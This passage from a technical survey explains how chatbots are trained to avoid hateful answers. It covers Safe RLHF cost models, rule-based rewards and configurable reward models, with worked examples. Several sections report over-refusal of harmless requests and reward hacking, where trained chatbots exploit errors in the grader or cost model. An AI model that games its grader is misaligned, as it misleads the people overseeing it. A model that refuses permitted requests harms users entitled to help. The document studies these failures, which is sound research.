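c_more is the cost of the more harmful answer, and c_less is the cost of the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which raises c_more relative to c_less. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

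Suppose the slur-generator request gets three answers: a refusal, a mildly hateful answer and a severely hateful one. Annotators mark the refusal safe and the other two unsafe. One cost model scores the answers −2, 1 and 3. Another scores each answer 4 lower, at −6, −3 and −1.

| Pair | Pairwise term, either model | Label terms, costs −2, 1, 3 | Label terms, costs −6, −3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely and mildly hateful | 0.13 | 0.36 | 4.36 |
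| Mildly hateful and refusal | 0.05 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| Severely hateful and refusal | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.32 |

The pairwise term is the same for both models, because a constant added to both costs cancels out. The label terms are much larger for the second model, because it puts both hateful answers on the safe side of zero. Its loss is highest on the pair of two hateful answers, where a comparison alone can't show that both are unacceptable.

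Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling an answer unsafe is then equivalent to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one. The boundary is zero for every request, so costs can be compared between requests, which is not always true of ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.

The comparisons still matter, because the labels alone would give both hateful answers scores above zero without ranking them. To test this, Ji, Liu and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm. GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbot to the original on harmlessness at most 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent for the chatbot trained with the cost model. The classifiers also differed from the cost model in other ways, so the missing rankings may explain only part of the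 gap.

### Training a helpful policy under a limit on cost

Dai and colleagues train the policy to earn the highest average helpfulness score while keeping its average cost below a limit. The policy is trained on

combined score = helpfulness − λ × cost

together with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The weight λ changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it.

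The table gives the three answers invented helpfulness scores that follow the guidelines, with the more complete hateful answer scoring highest.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Combined, λ = 0 | Combined, λ = 0.5 | Combined, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mildly hateful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Severely hateful | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The refusal has the highest combined score only when λ is above two thirds. If the policy complies too often, its average harm score exceeds the limit and λ rises until the refusal scores highest.

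Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable λ. A fixed weight could work as well if developers knew the right value in advance.

### What training did to harmful answers

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with little safety training, and ran the whole process three times. Each round used new answers from the latest version of the chatbot, and from the second round they added prompts that had drawn out harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

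The chatbot also became more helpful. In human ratings, the final version scored 238 points above the original on harmlessness and 364 points above it on helpfulness, measured on the Elo scale used in chess. Those gaps mean it would win about 80 and 89 per cent of comparisons with the original.

The 2.45 per cent is an average over many kinds of harm, so it does not show how often the final chatbot still gave hateful answers. The evidence on hate consists of individual examples. After the first round, the chatbot wrote a program that judged government officials by race, although it gave no harmful answer when asked for such a judgment directly. When told to play someone who believed that Muslims are dangerous, it argued for that view. The third-round chatbot refused both requests. But the researchers added successful attacks to the later training prompts, so these refusals may not carry over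 to new requests.

In an example from *BeaverTails*, the original chatbot endorsed an antisemitic claim when asked what Hitler got right. The trained version condemned the genocide but still credited Hitler with having a vision.

A separate harm score helped more with the first dataset than with the second. In 2023, a chatbot trained on a single overall preference beat the original on harmlessness in 68.6 per cent of comparisons, about 14 points less often than one trained with Safe RLHF. In 2025, Ji, Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison on three chatbots with the new data, and Safe RLHF's advantage was 0.4, 5.4 and 5.7 points. The single-preference chatbots already won more than 86 per cent of their comparisons, which left less room for improvement.

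### What a limit on the average allows

A policy can meet a limit on its average harm score and still give some hateful answers. If a refusal scores −2 and a severely hateful answer scores 3, a policy that gives the hateful answer to a share p of requests and refuses the rest has an average score of 5p − 2. It can give the hateful answer to up to 40 per cent of requests under a limit of zero, and up to 20 per cent under a limit of −1.

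Dai and colleagues first stated the goal as a cost of at most zero for every answer. They limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer. To leave a margin for error, they lowered the limit on the average from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. They tested the published Safe RLHF chatbot with one of the project's cost models. Its answers scored −12.50 on average, far below any limit used in training, yet 9.4 per cent of them scored above zero.

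The weight λ is the same for every request, so it can fall once the policy is safe on most of them. In the example above, if λ falls below two thirds, a hateful answer to the slur-generator request again scores higher than a refusal.

Peng and colleagues instead penalise max(0, cost), so that safe answers count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. With this change, the share of answers with a cost above zero fell from 9.4 to 3.9 per cent, and helpfulness also improved.

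GPT-4 rated both chatbots much lower, judging 51.2 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe and 72.0 per cent of the new method's. Most of the prompts in this evaluation came from the test sets in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which include hateful instructions. These prompts seem to have been harder, since even the original Alpaca did worse on them. The chatbots may also have learned to exploit errors in the cost model, which would lead it to rate their answers as safer than GPT-4 did.

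Other researchers have replaced the average with stricter requirements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot meets its limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These guarantees still depend on the accuracy of the cost model. If it gives a politely worded racist argument a cost of −2, a policy can write that argument and still meet the limit, even if the limit applies to every individual answer.

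### Errors in the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model reacts more to words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a user wants sensitive information from government databases. The answer is a refusal that describes the methods as dangerous and unethical, but the cost model rates it unsafe. This resembles ArmoRM's lower scores for explanations that named a stereotype.

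Their measurements suggest that the problem is very large. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model marked no more than 86 of those 714 as safe. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that over 90 per cent of a Safe RLHF chatbot's answers received a cost of zero or less. The prompts differed, and the two teams may have converted costs into verdicts differently. The printed examples are evidence that the cost model can react to keywords, but the totals are weaker evidence of how often it does.

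Pandit and colleagues also argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push safe answers' scores above zero. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. However, the loss Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every pair, so each of the five answers appears in four pairs and has its label counted four times.

When a safe answer has a cost of zero, each of those label terms pushes its cost down with a strength of 0.5. A comparison with a less harmful answer pushes its cost up, but with a strength below 0.5 if the other answer already has a lower cost. If the model could set every cost freely, and the rankings matched the labels, no safe answer would end up with a cost above zero.

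A real cost model cannot set every cost freely, because it has to score similar texts in similar ways. In the first round, the Safe RLHF cost model put 95.6 per cent of test answers on the correct side of zero. In the next two rounds, after the researchers had added harder prompts, the figure was only about 85 per cent.

Pandit and colleagues trained their own scorer on 2,500 labelled answers, including safe ones that contain sensitive terms, and used no comparisons. Human judges found their chatbot more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. They also changed how training enforces the limit on harm, so the better scorer may not account for all of the improvement.

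### Who decides where zero lies

With the label terms alone, a cost of zero means that annotators split evenly over whether an answer is safe, so a different group of annotators could put the zero point elsewhere. The split sets the answer's cost by the same formula that gave the best-fitting margin for a disputed pair. If 30 per cent of annotators miss a coded slur, the answer's cost is 0.85 and it still counts as unsafe. If 60 per cent miss it, the cost is −0.41 and the answer counts as safe.

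Ji, Hong and colleagues checked the cost model's zero point against human safety grades and found that it matched the graders' boundary between safe and unsafe. This shows that the model had learned the graders' standard well, but people elsewhere may not share that standard. The researchers warn that sensitivity to harmful content varies between regions and that the dataset contains little in languages other than English.

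The 70 annotators for *BeaverTails* worked through one company, and Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data. Some of the guidelines are also open to dispute. One calls for a cautious or affirming answer to an accurate statistic about a disadvantaged racial group. A developer who disagreed with that rule would have to relabel the affected answers and retrain the cost model.

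## Rule-based and configurable rewards: stating the policy in words

Developers can avoid some of that relabelling by writing their policy in words and having a language model apply it during training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. The company has used the method since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

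Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but they can be as general as "choose the response that is less harmful", and a reward model then learns from the resulting choices. OpenAI's rules are much more specific. The grades also go directly into the chatbot's reward, so no information is lost by having a reward model learn the rules from pairs of responses.

### From a policy to a score

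A content policy first sorts the requests. The research version covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each kind of request one of three responses:

- A hard refusal apologises briefly and says that the chatbot can't help.
- A soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, also acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help.
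- For all other requests, the chatbot should simply answer.

An assistant should give a hard refusal to a request for a slur generator, but answer requests to classify a hateful text or summarise a historical event.

Next, Mu and colleagues wrote 21 short statements that can be true or false of an answer, for example that it apologises, judges the user or contains disallowed content. A language model called the grader reads the request, the answer and one statement, and replies yes or no. Its probability of replying "yes" is the grade. The researchers found that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy.

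The rules also combine the statements into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The probability of each class is the product of the relevant grades, rescaled so that the five probabilities add up to one. Because the grades are multiplied, a harmful guide that opens with an apology has almost no chance of counting as ideal.

The grades and class probabilities, 20 numbers in all for a hard refusal, each get a weight:

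total score = ordinary score + w₁ × grade₁ + w₂ × grade₂ + …

The ordinary score comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each request. For a harmful request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. The rules already determine how these answers should rank, so nobody has to label them. For each pair, fitting minimises

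loss = max(0, 1 + total_worse − total_better)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to improve the grader's instructions.

### The slur-generator request with the rules added

Suppose the ordinary reward model has learned only what makes an answer helpful, and scores a working slur generator 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The example below uses only four statements, with their weights in brackets. All the scores, grades and weights are invented.

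| Answer | Apologises (0.5) | Says it can't help (1) | Judges the user (−1) | Disallowed content (−2) | Added score | Ordinary score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Slur generator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.80 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The added score reverses the wrong ranking. If every weight were a quarter as large, the totals would be 0.81, 0.61 and 1.55, and the slur generator would still come first. When all the weights are multiplied by k, the polite refusal's margin over the slur generator is

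margin = −1.5 + 3.05 × k

so the ranking changes only when k is above about 0.49. With β at 0.5, the simple chatbot from earlier sections would refuse 5 per cent of the time without the rules, 19 per cent with the quarter weights and 96 per cent with the full ones.

Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand. With small weights, only 2.9 per cent of the chatbot's answers to requests that called for a hard refusal had the ideal style. With weights ten times as large, 67.5 per cent did, and with fitted weights, 76.7 per cent. Even with the small weights, the chatbot scored above 90 per cent both on avoiding unsafe content and on answering harmless requests. In this experiment, then, small weights mainly affected how the chatbot refused. It had already been trained on examples of ideal answers, which may have helped it to refuse at all.

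Under OpenAI's rules, an ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement of inability, so a refusal that also explains the damage slurs do is not ideal. This standard is open to question, because the Peking University guidelines ranked such explanations as safer than bare refusals, and Kim and Kim found that stock refusal statements contributed to over-refusal. OpenAI's rules deliberately reward phrases that other reward models may learn to reward by accident, but they penalise the same phrases when a request is harmless.

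### What the experiments found

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots of about GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second on helpfulness data and human safety labels, and the third on helpfulness data with the rules. Members of the research team rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The combined measure, F1, is 2su / (s + u), where s is the share of answers without unsafe content and u is the share of harmless requests that the chatbot did not refuse.

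| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules achieved the best balance, but the human labels produced the safest chatbot. F1 also makes the helpfulness-only chatbot look safer than it was, because most of the test requests were harmless. The percentages are consistent with 330 rated answers per chatbot, with 21 unsafe answers from the helpfulness-only chatbot and 9 from the one trained with rules. Only about 70 requests called for a refusal. If all the unsafe answers were responses to those requests, the two chatbots failed on roughly 30 and 13 per cent of them.

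A larger test with 790 unsafe requests from real conversations had similar results. Three automated tools judged 69 to 86 per cent of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers safe, compared with 95 to 96 per cent for the chatbot trained with the rules and about 99 per cent or more for the one trained with human labels. A developer concerned mainly with hateful answers might therefore prefer the human labels, despite their lower F1, although Mu and colleagues do not report results for hate speech separately.

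### Vague instructions and outdated labels

The human-label chatbot at first refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to their instructions, which asked annotators to collect varied answers but did not say how many harmless requests should include a bad refusal. Only a third of them did, so the data contained three times as many refusals ranked good as ranked bad. The safety comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, yet this imbalance was enough to cause the chatbot's refusals. To fix it, the researchers added a low-ranked refusal to the answers for every harmless request.

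Vague instructions can also lead annotators to label by their own habits. When ranking answers about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a problem often means relabelling old answers or collecting new ones, and a change of policy can require the same work.

With written rules, the developer can instead edit a statement and fit the weights again, but still has to train the chatbot with the new reward. Mu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on a reward model that had learned from outdated safety labels. Adding the rules made the resulting chatbot safer and reduced over-refusal by about 10 percentage points. The rules also took work, since the researchers had to revise the instructions repeatedly until the grader classified their hand-labelled answers accurately.

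### A reward model that takes the policy as an input

OpenAI's method needs new statements or weights when the policy changes. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, instead trained a single reward model to apply whatever policy it receives. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model takes a conversation and a list of categories, each with a description of what it allows and forbids. It then predicts whether the chatbot's last answer is safe, and the score is

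score = ln(probability of "safe" / probability of "unsafe")

As in Safe RLHF's cost model, zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, but here changing the policy should change which answers fall on each side.

The model started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its training data included about 383,000 labelled examples from the public datasets BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and AEGIS 2.0. Jiang and colleagues made another 260,000 by changing the policies. For each conversation, a language model wrote one new category that would make the answer unsafe and another that would make it safe. The researchers then added or removed categories at random and worked out the label from those that remained. The same answer could be safe in one example and unsafe in another, so the model could not learn the labels from the answer alone.

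The remaining data consisted of 281,000 pairs. Most of these have one answer and two versions of a policy, one stricter than the other, instead of two answers to one prompt. A language model wrote the versions by listing the kinds of violation in a category, ordering them by severity and banning more or fewer of them. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the stricter version almost always caught what the looser one caught. They checked 100 of these pairs by hand and agreed with the order in 85.

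The loss has two parts. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The second is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to two policies instead of two answers, which pushes an answer's score under the looser policy above its score under the stricter one. If an insulting joke scores 1.0 under a policy that bans only threats and −1.5 under one that bans all insults, the margin is 2.5 and the second part of the loss is 0.08.

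Jiang and colleagues tested the model on CoSApien, a set of 200 requests with policies for organisations such as a game developer and an Arab book publisher. Its F1 was 94.6, compared with 86.9 for the best of the other models. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the model flags. Without the 260,000 examples with changed policies, the model's score fell to 81.5. On DynaBench, which has longer and more complicated policies, it scored 75.8, only slightly above the 73.4 of the Llama model it started from.

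The researchers also used it to train Mistral 7B chatbots under five CoSApien policies, with two training methods. These chatbots had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness under every policy with both methods. But with the reinforcement-learning method, they were less safe under all five policies than chatbots trained with the original Llama model as the scorer. Under the game developer's policy, 79.7 per cent of their answers were safe, compared with 86.9 per cent for the Llama-scored chatbots. Their higher combined score came from being more helpful.

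### Hateful answers under different policies

One test shows how the model treats hateful content. Jiang and colleagues took BeaverTails answers that each violated one category and scored them under a policy that forbade that kind of content, one that permitted it, and one that contained both clauses. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Kind of content | Answers | Flagged when forbidden | Flagged when permitted | Flagged with both clauses |
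|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 29 | 23 | 3 | 17 |
| Discrimination | 31 | 26 | 1 | 6 |
| Violence | 166 | 157 | 1 | 53 |

When the policy forbade the content, the model missed 11 of the 60 hateful or discriminatory answers, compared with 9 of the 166 violent ones. The gap of 13 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. It fits Ghazaryan and Dönmez's finding that reward models do relatively badly on discrimination, a weakness that stating the policy clearly did not remove here.

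Deleting a category from the policy had much less effect than permitting the content. Across all kinds of harm, the model flagged 84 per cent of the answers when the policy forbade them, 72 per cent when it didn't mention them and about 14 per cent when it permitted them. The model retains the usual standards from its training, so it will still give some protection if a developer forgets to include hate speech in the policy, but it may also penalise a topic that the developer left out in order to allow it.

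### When the grader is wrong

How reliably a written policy works depends on the model that applies it. In OpenAI's tests, the largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest only 43.8 per cent. The largest was right 96.9 per cent of the time about disallowed content, but a single mistake on that statement can be enough to rank a hateful answer above a refusal. In the worked example, if the grader gave the slur generator 0.1 for disallowed content instead of 0.9, the slur generator's total would rise to 1.80, just above the polite refusal's 1.75.

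Reward hacking can make such mistakes more common during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with written criteria for medical and scientific answers. When the grader newly marked a criterion as met, they checked whether three stronger models unanimously rejected that mark. For medical answers, the share of rejected marks rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one.

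Better grading did not help when the criteria were incomplete. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained chatbot, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original. Similarly, for hateful requests, a rule that bans slurs but does not mention polite arguments that a group is inferior could allow answers containing those arguments to score well. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes criteria harder to exploit by randomly leaving some out at each training step, and finds that dropping 30 to 50 per cent works best. However, this method can't add criteria that were missing from the start.

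More detailed guidance can improve the grades. *SAVeR²* reports that written response guidelines brought its grader's scores significantly closer to human ones. OpenAI's statements, however, describe refusal style in far more detail than hate, which falls under the single statement about disallowed content. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) breaks hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group and whether it is hostile to that group. A language model answers the questions, and a small decision tree combines the answers. This method was less accurate than ordinary training when the test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, but its accuracy fell less on other datasets.

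### Words whose meaning depends on the speaker

Some judgments about hate depend on facts that the text may not contain. For example, members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 social media posts that contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the affected communities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for a slur reclaimed in Black communities.

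Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved some models and made others worse. The models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations whichever label they chose. In another test, Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed language to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still lower than the score of about 0.74 a model would get by labelling every post as reclaimed, since about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses.

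This audit covers older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may read context better, but they would still have to guess who is speaking when the conversation doesn't show it. The wording of a definition can also change the result. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models gave less consistent labels when one definition included implicit hate speech and the other included exceptions.

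### A policy that permits demeaning content

A reward model that follows whatever policy it is given will also follow a bad policy. The game developer's policy in CoSApien permits hateful content about nationalities in stories about war, but forbids it about race, ethnicity, religion or sex. When a user asked for ways to put discriminatory remarks into a historical war game, the chatbot trained with the configurable model suggested slurs and demeaning jokes about nationalities, and warned that they could cause offence. A chatbot trained with LlamaGuard, which responds little to changes of policy, also suggested abuse aimed at race and sex. The configurable model's chatbot followed the policy more closely, although one of the terms it suggested is also an ethnic slur.

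Companies can write such permissions into their own rules. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document on acceptable chatbot behaviour. The document banned hate speech but, as Global News reported from the same investigation, made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One of its examples of acceptable output was a paragraph arguing that one racial group is less intelligent than another. Meta withdrew the passages about children but, according to PC Gamer, did not comment on this exception.

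This document both bans and permits much the same content, so a configurable reward model given it would receive contradictory clauses. When given such clauses, Jiang and colleagues' model flagged only 6 of the 31 discriminatory answers.

The exception was at least written down, so outsiders could object to it once the document leaked. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race, and distinguished between a platform letting users post such material and producing it itself. Willison (2025) found parts of the document nasty, but called documents like it some of the best available descriptions of how chatbots should behave and wanted AI companies to publish more about these decisions. If Meta had expressed the exception only through thousands of preference labels, outsiders would have had to infer it from the pattern of choices.
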